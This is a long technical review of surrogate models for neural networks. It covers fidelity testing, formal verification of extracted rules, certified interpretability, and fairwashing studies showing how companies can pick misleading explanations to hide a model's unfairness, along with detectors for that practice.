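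The same objection applies to the experiment by Ozaki and colleagues, who extracted trees from language models that fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, location and occupation. Their sample sizes guaranteed only 80% fidelity, at 90% confidence. Their template allows 360 sentences, and 6 of the 16 sample sizes they calculated are larger than that. Running each model once on all 360 would have given its exact behaviour. The trees added a readable summary of that behaviour, in which occupation mattered most and the most common rule linked "nurse" to "she".

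The objection is right that a team with a single claim already written down should test the network itself. A surrogate becomes useful when the team has many claims to check or doesn't yet know which to check.

One fidelity test can support many claims at once, which gives it a real but modest advantage over direct testing. If the surrogate and the network disagree on at most 0.1% of inputs in a region, then every property of the surrogate's outputs there also holds for the network, except on at most 0.1% of inputs. This includes properties that a reviewer proposes later. With direct testing, the bound on each claim gets weaker as claims are added, for the same number of runs. To be 95% confident about 100 claims together after 3,000 runs with no failures, the team would have to accept a failure rate of ln(100/0.05)/3000, or about 0.25%, for each claim.

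The tree is probably more useful for finding claims about the network. Nobody may have thought to test patients whose oxygen saturation is between 88% and 90% until the tree showed a path that sends some of them home. If the team then runs the network on such a patient and it outputs *discharge*, that output is evidence about the network regardless of how faithful the tree is.

A surrogate is also small enough to analyse exhaustively. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, use this to map where a simulated machine, such as a vehicle or a medical device, is safe:

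1. They run the simulator with randomly chosen settings and record a safety margin for each run. The margin is positive if the machine met its requirement and negative if it didn't.
2. They fit a surrogate that predicts the margin from the settings.
3. On runs that they kept back, they measure the surrogate's errors and choose a distance *d* so that the true margin lies within *d* of the prediction with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
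4. They search the surrogate for its lowest and highest predictions in a region. If even the lowest is above *d*, they mark the region safe. If even the highest is below −*d*, they mark it unsafe. Otherwise its status is unknown, and they split it and start again on the parts.

If the surrogate is poor, *d* is large and more of the map remains unknown, which makes the conclusion weaker but not false. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) uses a similar method, with a small neural network as the surrogate and verification software to search it.

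"Safe" on these maps still means safe with probability at least 1 − ε over the region, and the exceptions could all lie in one small part of it. If the team could bound the error on every input, the exhaustive search of the surrogate would be a proof about the original system.

A surrogate may also suggest why the network gives an answer. The hospital's tree suggests that blood oxygen is the reason, and the team can test this by changing the blood oxygen value in the network's input. The best recent evidence on how often such suggestions are right comes from studies of language models.

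### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers can download and inspect the weights of an open language model, but they can reach many commercial models only through an interface that returns text and perhaps some probabilities. So they study the open model and hope that the findings carry over to the commercial one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study published in June, tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The study calls the open model a surrogate, although nobody trained it to imitate the commercial model and it may be no simpler.

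Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to read. For every model, they computed the log-odds of "yes" over "no" from the probabilities that the interface returned. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution, which therefore comes from an intervention on the input. For the open models, they also looked at internal signals. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models, and its results for internal signals cover only five open models.

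| Level | What Chlenski and colleagues compared | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Log-odds of "yes" | 0.718 |
| Attributions | Change in the log-odds when a sentence is missing | 0.451 |
| Mechanisms | Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Mechanisms | Size of the internal change when a sentence is missing | 0.843 |
| Mechanisms | How closely that change lines up with the "yes" direction | 0.201 |

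The models agreed considerably more on answers than on which sentences those answers depended on. Measurement noise doesn't explain the gap, since repeated measurements put the highest attainable r² for attributions at 0.913 or more. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement fell to 0.168 on attributions and was 0.719 on predictions.

The high figures for attention mean that two models may attend to the same sentences, but attention in one model predicted the attributions of another with a median r² of only 0.002. A team with full access to an open model could therefore show that its attention patterns match those of other open models and still learn almost nothing about what their answers depend on. Deleting sentences provides much better evidence and requires far less access.

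The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 arises partly because most models get most questions right. Their log-odds form two clusters, one for "yes" and one for "no", and this alone produces a high correlation. Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", the figures are 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among those whose answer is "no", they are 0.407 and 0.429. When both models are right, they agree more on attributions than on predictions. The study therefore shows that a high score for predictions can come mostly from easy agreement about yes and no, much as label agreement can come from a common answer, but not that models in general agree more on answers than on reasons.

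An average r² also hides large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's own answer. In the top third, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and counting shared words 63%. In the other two thirds, Qwen was right 47% of the time. The ranking requires access only to the open model, so a team can tell in advance which predictions deserve more trust. Ranking by Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help.

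These results cover tasks with a fixed set of answers, while people mostly use language models to write open-ended text. Deleting a sentence can also produce an odd passage that affects models in ways unrelated to its content. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models' interfaces return no probabilities, so a safety team couldn't run even the prediction test on them.

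### Agreement with the network and agreement with the world

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, revised in 2026, makes a different criticism of fidelity, which is easy to misapply. He trains a network to predict a number, fits the best linear model to the network's predictions, and calls the R² between the two the linearity score:

λ(*f*) = 1 − (average of (*f(x)* − *g(x)*)²) / (variance of *f*)

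For a network that predicts medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92, so the linear surrogate closely matched the network. The network predicted the real costs with an R² of 0.87. The surrogate reached only 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs. Eshbaugh concludes that a surrogate can be faithful to a network and still miss the structure that makes the network accurate.

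That is a finding about the data. It would be a problem for someone who wanted to learn from the surrogate what drives insurance costs, or to use it in place of the network. A safety team wants to know what the network does, and the gap between 0.67 and 0.78 is no reason to doubt a claim about the network's outputs. The relevant facts are the 0.92 and which inputs account for the missing 0.08.

The insurance figures are also hard to reconcile. If Eshbaugh fitted and scored all the models on the same population, the surrogate could do worse than the ordinary linear model only because the network made errors that a linear correction would remove. Those errors would have to account for 0.11 of the variance in costs, out of a total network error of 0.13. The correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which suggests either that the network was poorly trained or that the data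 used for fitting and testing did not match.

Eshbaugh's second experiment does provide evidence about the network. He trained a network on California house prices from areas in the middle 80% of incomes, then compared it with its linear surrogate in that range and in the poorest and richest tenths. In the poorest tenth, λ was only 0.29, against about 0.65 in the middle, so a fidelity score from the middle would have overstated how well the surrogate represented the network in poor areas. In the richest tenth, λ was again about 0.65, but the network's typical error against real prices rose from 0.52 to 0.93. The fidelity score did not reflect this large loss of accuracy because the surrogate still matched the network about as well as it had in the middle.

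## Proving that an extracted rule holds for the network

The test on 3,000 patients could not rule out every unsafe discharge. To do that, the hospital needs a verifier, a program that uses the network's weights to check whether a rule holds for every input in a region at once. The rule can come from TREPAN, a doctor or a guess, because the proof concerns the network itself. An extraction method can make mistakes, as long as the verifier catches them.

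### A rule as a search for a counterexample

The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the rule's condition but makes the network produce an output that violates the rule's conclusion. If the verifier shows that none exists, the rule is sound.

Most verifiers handle networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two such units and two inputs between 0 and 1:

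N = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The rule is "if *x*₁ ≥ 0.8, then N ≥ 0.6". Each unit is either on (its input is positive) or off, which gives four activation patterns. Within each pattern N is a simple sum, so the verifier can check the patterns one at a time:

- **Both on.** N = 2*x*₁ − 1, which is at least 0.6.
- **Only the first on.** N = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1. The second unit is off only if *x*₂ ≥ *x*₁, so *x*₂ is also at least 0.8, and N is at least 0.6.
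- **Only the second on.** N = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The first unit is off only if *x*₂ ≤ 1 − *x*₁, so *x*₂ is at most 0.2, and N is at least 0.6.
- **Both off.** This would require *x*₂ to be at least 0.8 and at most 0.2, which is impossible.

No counterexample exists, so the rule is sound. If the conclusion is changed to N ≥ 0.65, the rule fails at (0.8, 0.5), where both units output 0.3 and N is 0.6.

A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰, so verifiers avoid listing them. Listing them is also unnecessary in this example, because a ReLU unit never outputs less than its input. N is therefore at least (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₁ − 1, which is at least 0.6. A cruder method that bounds each unit separately would fail, because either unit can output 0 for some value of *x*₂, and the method therefore guarantees only that N is at least 0.

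Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine linear bounds like this shortcut with branch and bound. When a bound is too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, for example one with a certain unit on and one with it off, and bounds each case.

### How hard the check can be

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) analyses four types of rule. Propositional rules put limits on single inputs, such as "blood oxygen below 88%". Oblique rules use weighted sums of inputs, and M-of-N rules count how many conditions hold. Monotonicity rules require that an output never falls when certain inputs rise, which a verifier can check by comparing the outputs of two copies of the network.

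Wurm proves that checking a rule of any of these types is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. If a rule is false, listing which units are on at a counterexample always gives a short refutation, because a computer can quickly solve the linear conditions that remain. A true rule may have no short proof. Wurm also shows how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, into a network and a rule, so a fast method for checking every rule would solve every such puzzle quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

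Thrun's early technique could already prove rules about small networks. Wurm, who knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, overlooks it.

A set of rules is consistent if some network could satisfy all of them at once. "If oxygen is below 88%, *keep*" and "if age is below 30, *discharge*" are inconsistent because both apply to a 25-year-old with 85% oxygen. At least one of them must be false for the hospital's network, and the team can work this out without running the network.

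A set of rules is exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for every input. Wurm proves that if a finite set of if-then rules about a ReLU network is consistent and exhaustive, the network's output must be the same for every input. If the output varied, some slightly altered network would also obey all the rules. The theorem applies to networks that output a number. A finite rule list can still determine every yes-or-no decision, as the full list of *NN2Rules* does. The theorem also doesn't cover rules whose conclusions include the inputs, such as "N = 2*x*₁ − 1".

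Co-NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that the hospital's network is hard to check. Vidal and Ferry make the same point about NP-hard problems in general. They report that mixed-integer programming solvers, which some verifiers use, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

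The annual verification competition shows how much the tools have improved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | What the tool had to prove or refute | Settled |
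|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Safety rules over regions of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes leave the answer the same | 18 of 18 |
| Two CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 160 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |

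A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every question about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000. But the VGG-16 claims covered only small changes to one photograph at a time, and some covered changes to just a single pixel. The ACAS Xu rules, like the hospital's rule, cover whole regions of inputs. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu rules, some checks took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them within a limit of about two minutes each. If the hospital's network is about as small as the ACAS Xu networks, a verifier could probably settle the 88% rule too, although a patient's record has more entries than the five inputs in ACAS Xu, and each extra input makes the search harder.

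Four tools also solved all 100 problems in a set built from 3-SAT puzzles, the type used in Wurm's proof. The puzzles had at most 100 variables, so this doesn't contradict the theorem.

Verifiers can be wrong. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, far more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but the competition can't confirm them. The people who set the problems had removed most questions with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT received penalties for ten answers on other problems, and the winner received one. The second-placed tool, which an AI coding assistant wrote over two months, received none. Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Without such a proof, a safety case also depends on the verifier having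 no bugs.

Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step. The rule N ≥ 0.6 holds with no margin, so a rounding error could violate it.

### Checking rules that explain one prediction

Anchor, a popular method, explains a single prediction with a rule that is supposed to guarantee it, whatever the values of the features the rule leaves out. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that a solver should be able to confirm such a rule. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, ran this check on Anchor and on LIME, which fits a simple local surrogate and reports the most important features. Their models were boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, not neural networks.

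In one example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor's explanation was the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad also fits this rule, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The solver repaired the rule to "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail", which guarantees that the model classifies every possible animal that fits it as a reptile.

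To build such a rule from scratch, the program starts with all the features of the input. It removes each one in turn and uses the solver to check whether the rest still guarantee the prediction. If they do, it leaves that feature out. For a bear that the same model classified as a mammal, the only feature left was that it gives milk.

Ignatiev and colleagues repeated the check on five datasets. An explanation counts as wrong if the solver finds even one counterexample.

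| Dataset | Anchor wrong | LIME wrong | Average conditions, Anchor | Average conditions, formal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchor's rules are short partly because they leave out conditions needed to guarantee the prediction. On the German credit data, rules that do guarantee it have nine conditions on average.

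Anchor's users usually expect a rule to be nearly always right for similar inputs. This test is stricter, and a rule with one counterexample in a million fails it. Some counterexamples are combinations of features that never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) excludes some of these by giving the solver background knowledge. With this knowledge, more than 60% of Anchor's explanations and more than 40% of LIME's were correct in most of its tests. But if the background knowledge is wrong about some future patient, the proof may not hold for that patient.

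### Bounding the largest disagreement

A team can also try to prove the linking premise itself, by bounding how far the surrogate and the network ever differ. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the maximum deviation between two models as

the largest value of D(*f(x)*, *f*₀*(x)*) over all *x* in C

Here *f* is the model under assessment, *f*₀ is a reference model that people already regard as safe, and D measures the difference between their outputs. C contains every input that could conceivably occur, however unlikely. One of the paper's examples is a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

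The calculation is exact and easy for two decision trees. Each leaf has one fixed output, so a program only compares pairs of leaves, one from each tree, that the same input can reach. Trees with 20 and 30 leaves need at most 600 comparisons. Wei and colleagues also give exact methods for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. They compute bounds for tree ensembles, but for neural networks they offer only a general search and leave better methods to future work. They recommend that experts look at the inputs where a large deviation occurs. They don't treat the deviation as a fault in itself, because the newer model may have learned something useful.

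In the two-unit example, 2*x*₁ − 1 is a surrogate for N. When *x*₁ is at least 0.8, the two never differ by more than 0.2. The surrogate is at least 0.6 there, so N's output must be at least 0.4. This bound is correct but weaker than the 0.6 from the direct proof, because it comes from subtracting the largest error even though the surrogate never overestimates N.

The 2026 competition included a more realistic case. Researchers had used a set of linear models, each for one region, to approximate a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The verifiers had to prove or disprove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the linear model throughout its region. Nine tools settled all 60 questions, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. In those 59 regions, any conclusion about the output that follows from the linear model also holds for the network, to within the margin.

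*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) has a similar aim for language models. The method replaces blocks of a transformer with simpler surrogates, gives each a certificate that bounds its error, and combines the bounds using a computer-checked theorem. Andric tried it on models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Later blocks can magnify earlier errors. If each block could double an error, twenty blocks could multiply it by about a million, and the combined bound would be useless. The method also starts from a chosen set of prompts, so a safety team would have to check whether a certificate covers any others.

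### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof about it. The paper studies small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers.

A model that takes a sequence of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the model on all of them would prove its exact accuracy without any explanation. If the proposed explanation is that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a program can check facts such as whether the larger of any two numbers gets more attention, which takes only 4,096 comparisons, and combine them into a lower limit on accuracy. The program assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so if the explanation is wrong, the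 limit will be low but still true.

Readers therefore do not have to trust the explanation, and they can use the proof to grade it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes two goals, a limit close to the true accuracy and a proof that takes little computation. A better explanation allows a tighter limit for the same computation, or the same limit for less, so these measures give some evidence of whether the explanation is faithful to the network.

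The main obstacle is that the small effects an explanation omits add up. If it omits 100 effects that could each lower a score by 0.01, the proof has to assume that all of them do so at once, although in practice they might mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues worked only with one-layer models without MLPs. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later researchers obtained useful proofs for transformers that do modular addition (adding on a clock face) and related operations, and more detailed explanations gave better bounds. That paper tries to build proofs from a crosscoder, a set of sparse features similar to a transcoder's. A proven bound on accuracy is still only a claim about how often the network is right.

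In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved statements about attention heads, the units that determine which positions a transformer attends to. They studied two heads in GPT-2 that earlier research had identified as detecting repeated words, using 60 prompts with a repeated name. For one head, they proved on all 60 prompts that the position with the most attention stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt inside the model change slightly. For the other head, they could prove this for only one prompt.

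They say that looking at single inputs can't reveal this difference. But the heads already differed on the 60 unchanged prompts, where one behaved as expected on all 60 and the other on 36. The proofs also cover no real text beyond the prompts themselves, because by their own calibration, even changes two to four times as large are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word. For deeper layers, some of the bounds are estimates from sampling, with a safety factor added.

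### Deploying the extracted model

If the hospital replaced the network with the tree, it would not need a premise linking the two, because any proof about the tree would be a proof about the deployed system.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method called VIPER for this purpose. It turns a network that controls something, such as a player in a video game, into a decision tree:

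1. The network plays first, and in later rounds the latest tree plays. The program records the situations that come up.
2. The program asks the network what it would do in each situation and adds the answers to the training data.
3. It draws a sample in which a situation has more weight if a mistake there would be costly. The weight is the network's estimate of the value of the best action minus that of the worst.
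4. It grows a new tree from the sample and repeats the process, then keeps the tree that plays best.

The first two steps matter because a tree that makes a mistake may end up in situations the network would never have reached. The third step gives priority to dangerous situations even if they are rare, whereas TREPAN first extends the tree where there are the most disagreements.

Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of the game Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. They also proved that a tree for a fuller version of Pong was robust to small input changes. In all three cases the tree performed as well as the network. The inputs were a few numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, not screen pixels.

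Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Wei and colleagues summarise the safety argument for this view. An explanation doesn't fully match the model, so an unusual input can look harmless in the explanation and still cause serious harm. Rudin also maintains that, for data with meaningful features, a carefully built interpretable model is often as accurate as an opaque one. The Rashomon effect, in which many models perform equally well, gives this some support. Vidal and Ferry point out that it lets people choose a model with other good properties without losing performance. However, the effect doesn't guarantee that any of those models is simple enough to read.

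Critics reply that readable models often perform worse, by an amount that depends on the task. On the heart disease data, Craven and Shavlik's trees made about 27 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than the networks they were extracted from. A hospital might accept those extra mistakes to get a proof, but it should account for them in the safety argument.

For images, accuracy falls much more, even with networks that are easier to verify but no easier to read. Ladner and colleagues list a network trained to resist small pixel changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It classified 57% of them correctly, and a verifier could prove that the answer was correct and stable for 35%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly. For open-ended text, nobody has a readable model that could replace a large language model.

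*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes replacing only part of the network. Its "verified distillation" installs a readable program as the attention mechanism for one task. It then adjusts only weights that have no effect when the program is removed, so the rest of the network can't learn to do the task without it. The proofs cover that mechanism on a stated set of inputs, and the paper doesn't aim to verify whole language models.

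### What a proof leaves open

A verifier checks the rule it is given, which may not be the right safety requirement. A network that never discharged anyone would obey the 88% rule, and so would one that sent home every patient at 89%, including those whose oxygen was falling fast. The rule also uses the recorded oxygen level, so if a loose sensor reports 95% for a patient whose true level is 85%, the rule doesn't apply to that patient. A rule also holds if no input can meet its condition, so the team should check that some real patients do.

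Other requirements are hard to write as conditions on the input. "If there is a pedestrian in the image, brake" is clear to a person, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Researchers have tried two ways around this, and both rely on another model to connect the proof to the real world.

In the taxiing example, a second network generates the camera images from four numbers, two of which give the aircraft's position and heading. The verifier proves its claims for every image the generator can produce from numbers within a given range. A real camera may produce other images, for example when there is glare on the lens.

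For text, researchers use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns small networks that recognise medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the embeddings. The verifier then had to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, finding proofs for 418 and counterexamples for 662. But a counterexample may be a point in the box that matches no actual sentence, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

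## Surrogates that agreed with the network and still misled

If a team cannot prove that a surrogate matches the network, it has to rely on measured agreement. Since 2019, researchers have published cases in which agreement was high, or even perfect, and the surrogate still misrepresented the model. In many cases the researchers set out to mislead, so this work shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

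### Correlated inputs

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, give an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that are always equal in the data. The model uses only *x*₂ and outputs 1 when it is at least 0. The surrogate applies the same rule to *x*₁ instead. Their outputs match on every input in the data, so fidelity is 100%, but the surrogate uses the wrong variable. They would differ only on inputs that never occur in the data, such as *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1.

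In Rudin's example, a surrogate mentions race although the model doesn't use it. Here the surrogate omits a variable that the model does use, which is a more useful error to someone with something to hide. If *x*₂ is race and *x*₁ is a harmless variable correlated with it, the surrogate makes a discriminatory model look fair.

Real inputs are rarely perfectly correlated, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a version for imperfect correlation. Suppose the best readable surrogate disagrees with the original model on 1% of people, and the best model of any kind that avoids race also disagrees with the original on 1%. Suppose too that a readable copy of this race-free model loses 0.5 percentage points of agreement if it must also avoid race. Then some readable surrogate that never mentions race disagrees with the original model on at most 1% + 2 × 1% + 0.5% = 3.5% of people. This figure gets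 smaller as the other inputs predict race better.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such surrogates mislead people, using records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students clearly wanted the model to leave out race and gender, and the features they most wanted it to use were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored both of the features the students most wanted. They also built three rule sets that imitated this model. The model was a readable rule set rather than a neural network, so some of the students could judge it directly.

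Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either the model or one of the rule sets and said whether they trusted the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court history | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rule set 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
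| Rule set 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rule set 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The instructions warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't help much. The fidelity scores didn't help either, because they differed by less than two points.

The groups had only about ten people each (9.1% is one person in eleven), but a jump from one in eleven to seven in ten is unlikely to be chance. The gap between 70% and 88% is one or two people, so the study doesn't show that adding jail and court history increased trust.

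A careful reader could have caught the problem from rule set 3 alone by checking its outputs rather than its wording. Its outputs differ from the model's for 1.8% of defendants. At worst, all of those defendants belong to the smaller of two racial groups. If that group makes up 40% of defendants, the gap between the two groups' rates of "risky" labels can differ between the rule set and the model by at most 1.8 / 0.4 = 4.5 percentage points. So if the model labels one group "risky" far more often than the other, the rule set does too, even though none of its rules mentions race.

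Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question an explanation. Their tool can answer a question such as "how does the model treat defendants of different races?" with a separate set of rules for each race. When they gave it to the six remaining students, only one trusted the model. With so few people, the true share who would trust it could be from under 1% to 64%. The remedy also works only if somebody asks about the right feature and the model's owner hasn't tampered with the tool.

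They also recommend explanations that capture causes. In the two-variable example, an intervention shows which variable the model uses, because changing *x*₂ alone changes the model's output and changing *x*₁ alone does not. ShapGAP, which compares feature contributions, would also reveal the swap if the contributions were computed by varying each input separately.

### Surrogates chosen because they look fair

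The bail rule sets reproduced nearly all of the model's decisions but hid the reasons for them. A company can go further by choosing a surrogate whose decisions are fairer than the model's. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting a false impression that a model is fair. They imagine a company that fears an audit and can choose which explanation to hand over. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that regulation and public opinion give companies a reason to appear fair, whether or not they are.

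To show that this is feasible, Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program called LaundryML. It searches for rule lists, in which the first rule that applies gives the answer:

1. It labels a group of people's records with the model's decisions.
2. It finds the rule list with the lowest value of (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules. Disagreement is 1 − fidelity, and unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The user sets β and λ.
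3. It bans one of the conditions in that list and searches again, then does the same for each of the other conditions. Repeating this on the new lists produces many candidates.
4. The user picks whichever candidate is most convenient.

Aïvodji and colleagues collected 50 candidate rule lists for each of 12 settings of β and λ. They kept those at most half as unfair as the model and chose the one with the highest fidelity. The models were random forests, which pool many decision trees. On US census data, the model predicted incomes above $50,000 at rates that differed by 13 points between men and women. The chosen list had a gap of 5.8 points and agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. A tool that ranks features by influence placed gender second for the model and last for the list. On data about reoffending, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%,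 which ought to make an auditor wary.

The same arithmetic as for the bail rules shows why 90.8% fidelity wasn't enough. If women make up a third of the records, a list can remove 7.2 points of the gap by disagreeing with the model on 2.4% of people. A list with 90.8% fidelity disagrees with the model on 9.2% of people, nearly four times as many.

LaundryML can also explain a decision about one person. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction, it found a rule list that agreed with the prediction and showed no unfairness among similar people. This was easy to achieve because each list had to agree with the model only about that one woman. A rule that rejects everyone would meet that requirement and treat men and women equally.

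In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues extended the test to four datasets and four kinds of model, including neural networks. They found surrogates less than half as unfair as the model, with fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 90% for credit default and 81% for reoffending. The credit figure means little because those models had unfairness gaps of only one to four points. The reoffending models had the largest gaps, of 14 to 31 points, and surrogates had to disagree with those models most often to hide the gaps.

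Surrogates tailored to one group of people mostly had similar fidelity and unfairness for people whose records had played no part in the search, so an auditor could not rely on new records to expose them. The surrogates also carried over to other models. One that agreed with a neural network on 95% of people agreed with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore update its model and keep the old explanation, and fidelity would seldom drop enough to reveal the change.

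### Attempts at detection

To narrow a gap between groups, a surrogate has to make different mistakes about each group, for example by turning down men whom the model accepts and accepting women whom it turns down. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that looks for this difference. For each group, it measures how often the surrogate's answer is yes when the model's is yes, and how often it is yes when the model's is no. The detector raises an alarm if these rates differ between the groups by more than a set threshold, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities. In one test on the reoffending data, halving the surrogate's gap made the divergence four times as large.

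A company that knows about the detector can still hide some or all of a model's unfairness. One model had an unfairness gap of 21.4 points. With the detection threshold at 0.2, a surrogate with no gap went undetected. At 0.1, the smallest gap a surrogate could show without being detected was 10.7 points, half the true gap. A lower threshold limits how much unfairness a company can hide, but it raises the risk of accusing a company whose surrogate is merely inaccurate.

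Honest surrogates tend to understate unfairness as well. Let T be the rate at which the surrogate says yes when the model does, and F the rate at which it says yes when the model says no. If both rates are the same for the two groups, then

surrogate's gap = (T − F) × model's gap

Suppose the model accepts 50% of men and 30% of women. If the surrogate accepts 90% of the people the model accepts and 10% of those it rejects, in both groups, it accepts 50% of men and 34% of women. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 even though nobody manipulated the surrogate. The detector finds nothing because the surrogate's error rates are the same for both groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude from this relation between the error rates and the gap that nobody can completely rule out fairwashing while the model is unfair. A surrogate that copied the model perfectly would be an exception.

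An auditor who can run this detector, or any other measure of a surrogate's errors by group, can more simply compute the model's gap directly. Direct measurement fails if the company gives the auditor altered answers, and a surrogate fitted to those answers would be faithful to the wrong model. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) looks for inconsistencies between two sources of information about the model. Its detection rate ranged from 37% to 80%, depending on how the company chose which answers to change, and was lowest for a method that changed as few as possible.

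*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses the same problem in explanations that state what change to an input would have altered the decision. Several such explanations are usually valid, so whoever provides them can often pick one that leaves out a sensitive attribute.

### Several faithful copies of one model

Fairwashing works because many surrogates can imitate a model about equally well but differ in other ways. These differences can also arise when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) studied networks trained to copy other networks, as a thief might copy a commercial model. They made variants of each copy by randomly switching off 1% to 10% of its units, producing 5,000 variants for most settings.

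On three census tasks, at least one variant disagreed with the original copy for between 20% and 100% of people. This share depends heavily on the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants disagreed with the copy on a random 0.1% of people, 99.3% of people would get a conflicting answer from at least one of them. On one of the tasks, predicting who had moved house in the past year, the share reached 100% although hardly any variant differed noticeably from the copy.

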